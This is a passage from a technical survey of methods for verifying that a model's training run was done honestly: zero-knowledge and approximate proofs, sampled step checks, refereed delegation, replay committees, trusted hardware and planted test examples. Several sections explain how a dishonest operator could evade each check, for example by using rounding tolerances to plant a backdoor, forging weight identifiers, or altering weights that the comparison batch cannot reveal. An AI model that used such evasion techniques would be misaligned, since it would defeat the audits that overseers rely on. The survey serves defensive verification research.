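Whether such a difference shrinks or grows over many steps depends on the loss. In the one-weight model with $x=1.5$ and a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies the gap between two runs by $1-0.25\times1.5^2=0.4375$, so the gap soon disappears. The gap can grow with the loss $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0. Its slope is $w^3-w$, so near the peak a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies $w$ by about 1.1 at every step. Suppose rounding puts one run at $+6\times10^{-8}$ and another at $-6\times10^{-8}$,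 about the size of a 32-bit rounding error for numbers near 1. After about 170 steps the runs are at 0.5 and −0.5, and they end at 1 and −1.

The loss of a deep network curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so rounding can lead two honest runs to different weights, even if both models are equally accurate.

### Training in fixed point from the start

The most direct solution is to do the actual training in fixed point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent in fixed point can reach high accuracy if divisions round to the nearest unit and the precision can vary. In their tests, the rounding rule alone made a difference of up to 11%.

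Those results leave the question open for large language models, whose optimisers handle numbers of very different sizes. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients. A gradient of 0.001 has a square of 0.000001. At a fixed-point scale of $2^{16}$, the smallest unit is about 0.000015, so that square rounds to zero. The optimiser divides by the square root of the average, so a zero can make the update far too large. Bfloat16 stores 0.000001 to within 0.4%, because its exponent adapts to the size of the number. A fixed-point program needs a finer unit for these averages than for the weights, which makes proving slower.

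Fixed-point training also loses the speed of a GPU's floating-point circuits. Garg and colleagues found that training directly in a large finite field is even slower, but the operator could use ordinary integers instead, as long as it follows the same rounding rules and nothing overflows.

### Encoding floating-point rounding exactly

One can also prove the floating-point run itself. The equations for adding two numbers must cover each step: finding the larger exponent, shifting the other number's digits to line up with it, adding, returning the result to standard form and rounding it. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023) gives a circuit for this with about $3w+3\log\lambda$ equations, where $w$ is the number of binary digits and $\lambda$ is the difference between the exponents. With $w=23$, one addition takes roughly 70 to 85 equations, whereas a fixed-point addition in R1CS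 needs none of its own.

Proving a whole network's computation exactly takes far longer than running it. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) compares its own approximate method with systems that encode each rounding. It estimates that an exact encoding of 32-bit arithmetic would need 22.6 billion equations for one forward pass of the language model GPT-2 over 32 tokens. The pass itself takes less than half a second, but proving it on one processor thread would take 45 hours and checking the proof would take 5.7 hours. The proving and checking times are extrapolations, because the proof was too large to run. A training step would add the backward pass and the update.

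A zkVM does similar work in software, which is why Ray and El Jazmi's proofs held far fewer records with floating-point arithmetic than with fixed-point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose building floating-point formats into the zkVM and checking only samples of the run.

Exact equations must also fix the order of every sum. If the circuit adds from left to right and the GPU added in pairs, an honest operator's values will fail the check. The operator must therefore train with a program that adds in a fixed order, and the proof must use the same order.

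*Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (Chen, Cheon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more efficient way to prove rounding for fixed-point numbers. It replaces the finite field with a *ring*, in which addition and multiplication work as usual but division is not always possible. In arithmetic modulo 9, for example, the polynomial $x-x^3$ moves every number to the nearest multiple of 3. For $x=7$ it gives $7-343=-336$, which is 6 modulo 9, and dividing by 3 gives 2, the rounded value of 7/3. For $x=4$ it gives 3, and dividing by 3 gives 1, the rounded value of 4/3. This reduces rounding to a few multiplications, which GKR can check like any others.

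Chen and colleagues took one second on a laptop to prove that 4,096 roundings of 16-bit numbers were correct. In a chain of 12 products of 128×128 matrices, each product took 3 minutes to prove, compared with 2.5 hours using ordinary GKR, where the numbers grow longer with every multiplication. The method was an early step towards proofs for approximate arithmetic, but it still accepts only one correctly rounded answer.

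### Equations that only have to hold approximately

Spain, a system by DeStefano and colleagues, allows each equation a small error $\varepsilon$. To check the division $z=x/y$, it requires $yz$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For 1/3, the value 0.3333 gives $3\times0.3333=0.9999$, which passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The prover can also show that $x\ge y$ by supplying a number $t$ whose square is close to $x-y$, since no real number has a negative square. This takes one equation, while bit decomposition takes one for each bit.

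ReLU, with input $x$ and output $z$, needs three equations:

$$s^2\approx z-x,\qquad t^2\approx z,\qquad (z-x)\,z\approx0.$$

The first two conditions make $z$ at least as large as $x$ and 0, up to the tolerance, and the third makes $z$ close to $x$ or 0. But the error in $z$ can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. If $x=0$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$, an output of $2^{-20}$ passes, because its square is exactly $2^{-40}$. This fits DeStefano and colleagues' machine-learning tests, which use $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$ to keep each operation's error below $2^{-20}$, about one millionth.

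To show that all the equations hold, the prover proves that their squared errors sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$, so no single error can exceed $\varepsilon$. An honest prover must be more accurate than that because its own errors also add up. If a million equations have equal errors, each error can be at most $\varepsilon/1000$. The machine-learning tests therefore ran in 128-bit floating point. An ordinary bfloat16 run, with errors of up to 0.4% in each rounded result, would fail.

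Only the equations are approximate. The prover commits to its values, the verifier then chooses a large random prime, and an ordinary exact sumcheck modulo that prime verifies the total. The table compares Spain with the exact encoding and with zkGPT, a system built only for fixed-point inference with GPT-2:

| GPT-2, one pass over 32 tokens | Equations | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact floating point (extrapolated) | 22.6 billion | 45 h | 5.7 h |
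| Spain | 42 million | 750 s | 78 s |
| zkGPT | not reported | 64 s | 5.8 s |

Spain generates proofs 210 times faster than the exact encoding, but zkGPT is about 12 times faster still. For GPT-2, checking a Spain proof takes longer than running the model, even when 16 passes are checked together. DeStefano and colleagues expect newer commitment schemes to speed up the slowest parts at least tenfold. Spain is interactive and not zero-knowledge, so it would suit the hospital better than the lender.

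### Sumcheck with a tolerance

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, make the sumcheck itself approximate. The prover and verifier both compute with rounded real or complex numbers. The verifier accepts a round if the two sides of its check differ by no more than a small tolerance, which starts at $\delta$ and halves each round. It is meant to reject any claimed sum that is off by more than a larger amount, $\Delta$.

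The tolerance lets a prover cheat in a way that exact sumcheck does not. In a finite field no claim is approximately right, and a wrong claim passes only if the verifier happens to pick one of a few bad numbers. Over the real numbers, errors have a size, so a prover can shrink an error gradually until it falls within the tolerance.

Suppose the claimed sum is too high by 1 and the round polynomials have degree 2. The prover adds $(1-x)^2$ to the honest polynomial. This term is 1 at $x=0$ and 0 at $x=1$, so the polynomial's two values add up to the false claim and the check passes exactly. The verifier then picks a random $r$ between 0 and 1, and the error becomes $(1-r)^2$, which is 0.25 when $r=0.5$. If the prover does the same in every round, the error after ten rounds is typically about two billionths. If the last check tolerates an error of that size, the verifier accepts a sum that was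 off by 1.

Bitan and colleagues bound how far an error can shrink over all the rounds together. For $v$ rounds, polynomials of degree $d$ and challenges from a set $S$, the probability of accepting a claim that is off by more than $\Delta$ is at most

$$\frac{vd}{|S|}+2^v\left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c}.$$

The exponent depends on where the challenges come from. For $d=2$, the constant $c$ is about 5.9 on an interval of real numbers and about 4 on the *unit circle*, the set of complex numbers of size 1. The circle is better because powers of its points always have size 1. On the real line, $0.5^{20}$ is about one millionth and $2^{20}$ is about a million, so a polynomial can be tiny over a wide stretch and huge elsewhere. A polynomial that is large somewhere on the circle is small only on a small part of it.

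For the sums of 1,024 products in the layer described earlier, $v$ is 10. Catching a false claim half the time then requires $\Delta$ to be about $2^{51}$ times $\delta$ on the circle, or $2^{74}$ times on the interval. For lists of a billion numbers, Bitan and colleagues optimise the bound numerically and get a ratio of $2^{111}$ on the circle. Reducing the second term in the formula to less than $2^{-30}$ increases the extra precision they need from 111 bits to 227. Software can provide this precision by combining several machine words for each number, but bfloat16 has only eight significant bits.

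The required precision rises sharply if the operator wants a single file that anyone can check. Such a file is a Fiat–Shamir proof, so a cheating operator can retry each round in private until the error shrinks more than usual. Bitan and colleagues show that the operator can make progress this way in every round, and their bound for a single round is about $2(\delta/\Delta)^{1/(vd)}$. With ten rounds, 100 bits of security therefore requires about 2,000 extra bits of precision. They conjecture that running many copies in parallel would achieve the same security with less precision.

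### From one sum to a whole circuit

Bitan and colleagues left open how to extend their approach to GKR. One obstacle is that comparing whole matrices at a single random point works less well with real numbers. Suppose one entry of a 1,024×1,024 matrix is off by 1. The matrix's multilinear extension has 20 variables, and each multiplies the error by $r$ or $1-r$, where $r$ is the random point's coordinate for that variable. If the coordinates are between 0 and 1, the error typically shrinks to about two billionths. In a finite field, any nonzero difference at the random point is enough to reveal the error.

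Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, then gave a version of GKR for layered circuits of additions and multiplications. Let $C(x)$ be the result the circuit would give with perfect arithmetic, and $y$ the operator's claim. The protocol has two thresholds, $\Delta_0<\Delta$:

- If $|y-C(x)|\le\Delta_0$, an honest prover always succeeds.
- If $|y-C(x)|>\Delta$, the verifier rejects any prover except with a small probability that the parties choose beforehand.

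The protocol provides no guarantee between the thresholds. Some gap between them is unavoidable because the verifier also rounds, and a check loose enough to accept honest rounding will also accept some deliberate errors.

Each layer ends with two claims about the next layer, because every addition or multiplication has two inputs. Ordinary GKR merges the claims by moving to a random point on the line through their two points, but that point is usually off the unit circle. For example, the midpoint between 1 and −1 is 0. Das and colleagues keep both points and merge the values instead. The prover claims values $a$ and $b$, then the verifier draws a random $\lambda$ from the circle and continues with $a+\lambda b$. Errors of 0.3 in $a$ and −0.3 in $b$ cancel at $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=i$ the merged error has size 0.42. The prover has to send both values before it sees $\lambda$, so it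 can't arrange for the errors to cancel.

To choose the tolerances, Das and colleagues start at the input layer, where the verifier can check the last claim directly, and work backwards. At each earlier check, they calculate how large an error must be to stay detectable even after an unlucky challenge. The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

$\Delta$ may still have to be far larger than $\Delta_0$. Consider ten layers with a million operations each. Numbering a million operations takes 20 bits, and each layer needs three such numbers, so there are 60 rounds per layer and 600 in total. For an error probability of 1/2, the security bound allows for a loss of about 27 bits per round, which would make $\Delta$ about $2^{16{,}000}$ times $\Delta_0$. This is sufficient for security but may be much higher than necessary. In Bitan and colleagues' example with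 a billion numbers, the loss was under four bits per round, because they tracked the error through all the rounds instead of assuming the worst case in each.

Both papers contain theorems but no working systems. Das and colleagues prove that the operator can produce its messages with about $S\log S$ operations for a circuit of $S$ gates, once it has sufficiently accurate values for every gate. They also give zero-knowledge and two-message versions. But they report no running times, and their circuits would need polynomials in place of functions such as ReLU and softmax. Bitan and colleagues say that a complete succinct argument also needs a polynomial commitment that stays secure when the values are approximate.

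### What a small permitted error can do to a model

An operator could combine these methods with an ordinary GPU run. After each step, the operator would recompute the update in high precision, prove the result, and show that the GPU's weights lie within a looser tolerance of it. The tolerance has to be wide enough to cover honest rounding, so a dishonest operator could deliberately alter the weights within it.

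When a run reaches 0 in the example with minima at −1 and 1, an allowance of $6\times10^{-8}$ in one step lets the operator choose which minimum becomes the final model, even if every later step is exact. The one-weight regression is much safer. Each step shrinks earlier errors to 0.4375 of their size, so an allowance of $\Delta$ per step can never move the weight by more than $\Delta/(1-0.4375)$, or about $1.8\,\Delta$. A tolerance may therefore be acceptable for simple models with one minimum but dangerous for deep networks.

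Even a tolerance as narrow as honest rounding leaves the operator a lot of freedom. If the operator can round each weight up or down at each step, the hospital's run of 3,000 steps with a million weights contains three billion such choices. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* raises the possibility that an operator might secretly modify its training software and use rounding that nobody can verify to hide extra computation on a monitored server.

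Bitan and colleagues note that if a prover controls the direction of each error, somebody has to work out how far those errors can move the result. They call this an inherent challenge for machine learning. Spain has the same limitation because it bounds the error of each operation but leaves the user to work out the accumulated error.

Proving the whole run as one computation would limit the final error, but honest operators might fail the check. The final weights would have to be close to those of a run with exact arithmetic, and an ordinary GPU run of a deep network can drift far from those weights.

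A tolerance that looks negligible can also be large compared with the gradients. If a model has 7 billion weights and its full gradient has length 0.1, a typical entry is $0.1/\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about one millionth. Spain's machine-learning settings allow an error of the same size in a single operation. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move by 0.0001 in a step. An operator who could shift such a gradient by two millionths could reverse the direction of the update. Over 10,000 steps, errors no larger than that could move the weight by as much as 1.

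Allowing a percentage error instead of a fixed amount would protect small gradients better, and DeStefano and colleagues list this among their future work. But an honest operator would sometimes fail a percentage limit on the finished gradient, because rounding alone can produce an error of 100% when large terms nearly cancel. The sum of 256, 1, 1 and −256, for example, came out as 0, 1 or 2 depending only on the order of addition.

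## Checking samples of the run or repeating it

Proving every step of a long run can take a thousand times as much computing as the training itself. A customer who can't pay for that can ask for proofs of a few random steps, hire a second operator to repeat the run, or rely on special hardware. These checks are much cheaper, but the customer has to trust somebody or accept that some kinds of cheating will go undetected.

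### Proving a random sample of steps

In VeriML, the 2019 system by Zhao and colleagues, the operator proves only the steps that the customer picks:

1. The customer supplies a random seed, which determines the batches.
2. The operator trains and records a short identifier of the weights after every step. It also saves the weights themselves at regular intervals. At the end it sends the customer the full list of identifiers.
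3. The customer picks some steps at random.
4. For each one, the operator recomputes the weights from the nearest saved copy. It then proves that the step turns weights with one identifier into weights with the next.

The operator has to send the list before it learns which steps the customer will pick. Otherwise it could run only those.

If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false, one random check misses them with probability $1-f$. All of $k$ independent checks miss with probability $(1-f)^k$, so the customer catches the operator with probability

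$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Share of steps that are false | 14 checks | 100 checks | 459 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% (one step in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% | 4.5% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so sampling saves the most on long runs. For VeriLoRA's slowest model, proving 459 of 10,000 steps would take 32 hours and cost about $63, compared with 29 days and $1,400 for proving all of them.

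Zhao and colleagues consider 10 to 15 checks appropriate because they assume the operator cheats only to save money and so must skip many steps. An operator that wants to plant a backdoor may need only one false step in 10,000, which 459 checks will usually miss. Interactive oracle proofs don't have this weakness, because their encoding spreads a single error widely.

Sampling also doesn't help when the model is small. For a network that reads handwritten digits, proving one training step on a batch of 128 images took 16.7 seconds, and checking the proof took 1.2 seconds. Checking 459 proofs would take the customer nine minutes, while an ordinary laptop could train that network for 3,000 steps in under a minute.

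A more serious problem with VeriML's identifiers is that the operator can find different weights that share the same one. Hashing all the weights inside a proof would take too long, so the operator multiplies them by random coefficients from the customer, adds up the results and hashes only the sum. But the operator knows the coefficients before it sends its list of identifiers. With coefficients 2 and 3, for example, the weights (5, 1) and (2, 3) both give 13 and so have the same identifier. In linear regression, where the new weights depend linearly on the old ones, an operator could apparently invent the whole list without training, wait for the customer's picks, and solve two equations to find weights that fit. A commitment that covers every weight separately, as in later systems, would prevent this.

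### Paying for a model before seeing it

The customer could recompute the chosen steps itself, but it would have to see the weights, and weights from late in the run are almost the finished product. Zhao and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs so that a customer can't take the model and leave without paying. Payment then goes through a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together:

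1. The operator encrypts the final weights with a key $k$ and sends the customer the encrypted file and the hash of $k$.
2. The customer deposits the fee in a program on the blockchain that pays whoever reveals a string with that hash.
3. The operator reveals $k$ to collect the fee, and the customer uses it to decrypt the file.

This exchange does not prove that the encrypted file contains the model the operator trained. Proving the encryption too would take about 4.2 million equations for every 300 blocks of data. Even the digit network fills 25,408 blocks, so it would need about 356 million equations. Zhao and colleagues assume that an operator who has already done the training gains nothing by sending a different file, but this assumption again does not cover an operator who wants to plant a backdoor. They suggest adding a separate protocol, FairSwap, which uses Merkle trees to check a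 large file.

The operator is also at risk. A customer can falsely claim that a proof failed and abandon the deal after the operator has paid for the computing. Deposits don't fully solve this, because the program on the blockchain can't easily determine which side is lying.

### Two operators and a referee

A customer that can share its data with a second operator needs a way to settle disagreements between the two without repeating the run itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum solved this problem for ordinary programs with *refereed delegation*, in which the two sides narrow down their disagreement until only one small calculation is left. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to neural networks:

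1. Each operator sends hashes of its training state at, say, 20 points in the run. For the hospital's 3,000 steps, these points are 150 steps apart. The hospital looks for the first point where the hashes differ.
2. Both operators rerun the 150 steps before that point and send hashes from within them. They continue in this way until a single step remains.
3. For that step, each operator sends one hash for every operation, such as a matrix product. The hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs. The hospital finds the first operation on which the operators disagree.
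4. If they disagree about which operation comes next or which inputs it takes, the hospital consults the agreed program, an earlier operation or a Merkle path. If they disagree only about the output, it computes that one operation.

In the fixed-point run from earlier, the stored weight went from 8 to 16, 19 and 21. Suppose a second operator reports 8, 16, 21 and 22. The disputed step starts at 16. Both operators report a slope of −12 there, but the first reports an update of −3 and the second −5. The hospital multiplies −12 by the learning rate, 4, divides by 16, gets −3 and rejects the second operator's result.

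With 20 points at each level, the operators rerun less than 6% of the training. The hospital needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes. If at least one operator is honest, the hospital is certain to accept the correct weights. But if both cheat, it ends up with a wrong model, and no dispute arises if they cheat in the same way. It should therefore choose companies that are unlikely to collude and don't rent the same data centre.

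A lazy second operator might also copy the first one's answer. To prevent this, the hospital can require each operator to send a salted hash of its result before either reveals anything. *Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) addresses the same problem in a blockchain whose members repeat each other's training. It requires each member to hash the errors on individual examples, which the finished weights don't reveal. But a member can compute those errors with only a forward pass, so it could apparently still skip the backward pass and copy the weights.

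### Making the two runs agree exactly

Refereed delegation only works if two honest operators get identical weights, but floating-point rounding normally differs between GPUs. To avoid this, Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions within every sum. Different threads can compute different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but each entry's terms have to be added one after another.

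On an Nvidia A100, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer with RepOps than with PyTorch, a standard library. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. On a T4, a card with less memory, training the smaller model took 374% longer. Two operators training the smaller model on A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. The comparison with PyTorch uses 32-bit numbers throughout, because RepOps supports no other format. Operators normally train in bfloat16, and the A100 is rated 16 times faster in that format, so the real overhead is greater. RepOps also can't yet spread a run over several GPUs.

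The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* lets each GPU add in its own order. "Optimistic" means that the customer accepts the model unless an auditor repeats the run and objects. The operator computes in 64-bit numbers, rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits and logs the rounding direction when a value is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that it rounds to whole numbers. It gets 7.5000001, rounds up to 8 and logs "up". The auditor's GPU gets 7.4999999, which would round down to 7, but the auditor follows the log and also continues with 8.

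With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for the language model GPT-2. Training took the operator 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed logs for the image classifier take up 96 MB per step, or 288 GB for 3,000 steps. The auditor needs only about 25 of the logged entries in each step, but nobody can predict which ones.

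The operator could also write false entries in the log. An auditor should follow an entry only when its own value is close to the midpoint, but the correction rule as printed doesn't include this test. Under the printed rule, an auditor that computed 7.8 would follow a logged "down" and continue with 7. Even with the test, an operator that knows which GPU the auditor uses has some choice over how values near the midpoint are rounded. The paper argues that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the operator's choosing, but leaves a full analysis to future work.

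### Replaying part of the run with a tolerance

A verifier that allows small differences doesn't need to reproduce the operator's arithmetic exactly. In *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the operator saves the weights at intervals, along with the batches and settings. The verifier repeats some stretches of the run and accepts the run if its weights end up close enough to the operator's. It concentrates on the stretches where the weights changed most, so a forger can try to avoid being checked by keeping its false updates small. Zhang and colleagues recount that other researchers, and then the original team, found practical attacks that exploit the tolerance.

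*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. A committee starts from the operator's saved weights, repeats a stretch of up to several thousand steps, and computes the gradient on one batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the operator's. It then takes about two dozen percentiles of the sizes of the differences between the two gradients and compares each with its own limit. The limits come from replaying honest training on different GPUs beforehand (ten models in the tests) and tripling the largest differences.

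A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues tested this by pushing selected predictions toward wrong answers as far as each check allowed. For an image classifier, a distance check in the style of proof of learning let 60% of the attacks succeed when the committee replayed one step at a time, and all of them when it replayed ten or more. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the success rate was 0% for single steps and 100% for 2,000 steps at a time. No attack succeeded within OVIG's limits. OVIG also caught simpler cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch, and rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches.

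These results apply only to stretches the committee replays. In the main overhead estimate, a million-step run has 500 stretches and the committee replays 25, so a single false stretch goes unchecked 95% of the time. Su and colleagues estimate that this adds 14.3% more computation. Five members who each repeat 5% of the steps would normally add 25%, so they seem to assume that replaying is faster than training.

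The operator also pays a deposit, which it loses if it fails the check. For a 5% audit, the deposit is $493. Each deposit in the paper's table equals about $24 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's costs, so it deters an operator that would gain about $24 by cheating. If planting a backdoor in one stretch were worth $10,000 to the operator, a 5% audit would need a deposit of about $190,000.

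OVIG also misses changes that don't affect the gradient on the comparison batch, and the operator knows in advance which batch that is. For example, if a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in every example of the batch, the operator can set $w_2$ to anything without changing the gradient. The Qwen3 layer in the tests has 9,728 inputs, so with any batch of fewer tokens, the operator can similarly change the weights without affecting the gradient. None of the attacks tested in the paper used this method. Choosing the comparison batch at random after the operator has committed to its weights would make such an attack much harder.

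OVIG needs a majority of the committee to be honest, while refereed delegation needs only one honest member. OVIG also gives the committee access to the training data, so the lender can't use it.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use sampling to check *pre-training*, the first and largest phase of training a language model. Their design is for regulators who need to know whether a company's run matched its declaration. Nobody has built it, and the costs below are estimates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters:

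1. Before the run, the trainer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights. It then proves one training step on records that an auditor picks.
2. During the run, it uses software that always gives the same result, and hashes six tables of intermediate values in every layer at every step.
3. The auditor's own devices, attached to the cables between machines, hash the network traffic. Without them, the trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place, or leave steps out of the record.
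4. The auditor picks a step, a table and some entries. The trainer reruns the step on its GPUs and passes the values to a zkVM, which checks them against the hashes and proves that each chosen entry follows from its inputs.

The zkVM would have built-in circuits for floating-point arithmetic, at about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, so the proof would cover the GPU's rounding. Proving a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The suggested plan for a run of 100,000 steps includes ten such proofs and more than 10,000 smaller ones. Together they would cost $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget.

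The trainer's own overhead would be 2–10%. Most of that comes from making the software deterministic, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The rest is an estimate for hashing. Large runs usually split each layer among several GPUs, and the available deterministic software for combining their results loses 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. The 2–10% figure excludes this loss, on the expectation that someone will write faster software.

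For each matrix it checks, the auditor samples 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is about $10^{-20}$. But a trainer that altered 0.01% of the entries in one of the largest weight matrices, or about 87,000 of 872 million, would escape detection 63% of the time, even if the auditor checked that matrix at that step. And if 1% of all steps were false, the ten full-step proofs would have a less than 10% chance of finding one. The smaller proofs cover more steps but check much less of each one. The design is much better at detecting large undeclared runs, because the network devices can count the steps.

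Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done, even for a model with a million parameters. If this turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults also flip bits at random, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a single flipped bit looks the same as deliberate tampering.

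### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip can use a key that stays inside it to sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. The customer checks the signature instead of a proof of the arithmetic. The environment can also keep the data secret, which would suit the hospital. The technology is already widely used elsewhere. According to Allen and colleagues, it helps assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

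The customer has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts a key. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* warns that a key stolen from a single GPU removes all the security, because whoever holds it can sign false statements. Running inside the environment also slows training somewhat. For international agreements, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, and estimate that new ones designed for verification would take six to ten years.

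### Planting examples in the data

vTune lets a customer test a fine-tuned language model by sending it a few prompts, even if the operator never hands over the weights. The customer adds a small number of examples to its data, usually well under 1%, in which the question ends with an unusual phrase and the answer begins with another. After training, the customer sends prompts with the first phrase and checks whether the model replies with the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets and on models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They report that the method adds about 1% to the operator's work and doesn't harm the model's performance.

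They also report that an operator that hadn't trained on the data would pass with a probability of only about $10^{-40}$. This calculation treats each matching reply as an independent guess. But the planted examples appear to share one answer phrase, so an operator that guessed it would match every time. If the operator has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the phrase, its chance of passing is also one in a billion, which is still very small but doesn't fall as the customer sends more prompts.

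vTune is mainly useful against an operator that does no training at all. In the experiments, a model passed if it gave the planted reply to at least 10% of the test prompts, so an operator that ran one epoch instead of three, or used half of the records, would probably pass. It could also leave out the privacy noise or add a backdoor of its own and still pass.

### Comparing the checks

The table includes a full proof for comparison.

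| Check | What the customer relies on | Operator's cost | Customer's cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Cryptography and correct equations | Often 100 to 10,000 times the training | Milliseconds to minutes | Every step followed the program |
| VeriML | The same, with better identifiers | One proof per chosen step | Checking those proofs | A large share of false steps is unlikely |
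| Verde | One honest operator | Two runs, each 1.7 to 4.7 times as long in Llama training tests | Two fees, and one operation in a dispute | The exact result of the agreed program |
| Rounding logs | One honest auditor | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus large logs | Paying an auditor to repeat the run | The agreed run, apart from some rounding choices |
| OVIG | An honest majority, and an operator that cheats only for money | A deposit and saved weights | Paying a committee (14.3% extra computing in total) | No large gradient differences in the replayed stretches |
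| Proposal for pre-training | The auditor's network devices and cryptography | 2–10%, plus the proofs (estimates) | Network devices and checking proofs of about 200 KB | Large deviations are likely to show up |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, and no stolen keys | Some slowdown | Checking a signature | The named program ran, if the chip is secure |
| Proof of learning | A tolerance that attackers have exploited | Saving weights at intervals | Repeating parts of the run | Little against a skilled forger |
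| vTune | An operator that can't spot the planted examples | About 1% | A few prompts | The model learned from some of the planted data |

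## Proving facts about the trained model instead of the run

The hospital ordered 3,000 training steps to get a model that predicts readmissions. If it could check the model directly, it might not care how many steps the operator took. Several designs therefore prove facts about the finished weights rather than the training history. This can take far less computing.

Proving that the run was correct also doesn't assure the hospital that the model is good. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that an operator can execute the agreed program perfectly and still deliver a poor model, because the data were skewed or a neural network got stuck in a poor local minimum. They want the verifier to reject such a model even though the computation was correct.

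### How good the best available model is

A customer with fresh records can easily measure a model's error rate. The number of records needed depends on the precision the customer wants, not on the size of the model. By a standard statistical bound, the hospital can use its 5,000 held-back records to estimate the error rate to within 1.7 percentage points with 90% confidence.

It is harder to know whether that error rate is good. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model that is 80% accurate. The model is nearly as good as possible if the best of its kind would reach 81%, but the seller has done a bad job if the best would reach 99%.

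Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare the model with the best one in a class $H$, such as all networks of a given shape. Let $L_D(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ gives the wrong answer on a new record from the population $D$. The model is $\varepsilon$-good if

$$L_D(h)\le \min_{f\in H}L_D(f)+\varepsilon.$$

In *PAC verification* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the prover and the verifier each draw their own records from $D$ and exchange messages. The verifier then outputs a model or rejects. For every population $D$, two conditions must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

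- *Completeness:* with an honest prover, the verifier outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model.
- *Soundness:* with any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects or outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model.

This definition has no committed dataset. The claim is about all the patients the hospital might treat, and the hospital's records are only a sample of them.

If the best model in the class makes almost no errors, the hospital can test the operator's model on a few records. Otherwise it also needs evidence that no other model in the class would do much better, and the prover can help provide it.

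### A certificate that no rule does much better

Suppose each patient has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the model predicts readmission for everyone at or above a threshold. The operator proposes a threshold of 0.5. It admits that 6% of all patients score below 0.5 but need readmission, and that another 6% score 0.5 or more but don't need it. The rule is therefore wrong for 12% of patients.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the errors on patients who score 0.5 or more and don't need readmission, and raising it wouldn't fix the errors on patients who score below 0.5 and do need it. Every threshold is therefore wrong for at least 6% of patients, so the operator's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best threshold. The hospital only has to check the two percentages against its own records to confirm this.

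Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with $d$ separate thresholds, for example one for each of $d$ groups of patients. The operator sends a long list of percentages, and a statistical test can check the whole list against the hospital's data using about $\sqrt d$ records, while learning the thresholds takes about $d$. For 10,000 thresholds, that is 100 records instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without a prover, even estimating how well the best rule performs would take nearly $d$ records.

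However, the same paper constructs a class of functions for which verification takes about as many records as learning. Shafer also cites a lower bound for every class, under which the verifier needs at least about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $d$ is now the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex the class is. With a VC dimension of one million and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 10 million records, ignoring constant factors, or 100 times as many as the hospital has. The bound is for the least favourable population, so real data may require fewer.

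Some protocols are designed for a verifier with less access to data than the operator. In one by Goldwasser and colleagues, the operator can look up the right answer for any input, while the verifier has only random examples. The verifier asks the operator for answers and catches false replies by hiding questions it can already answer among the others. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for more classes of functions with binary inputs. None of these protocols covers deep networks.

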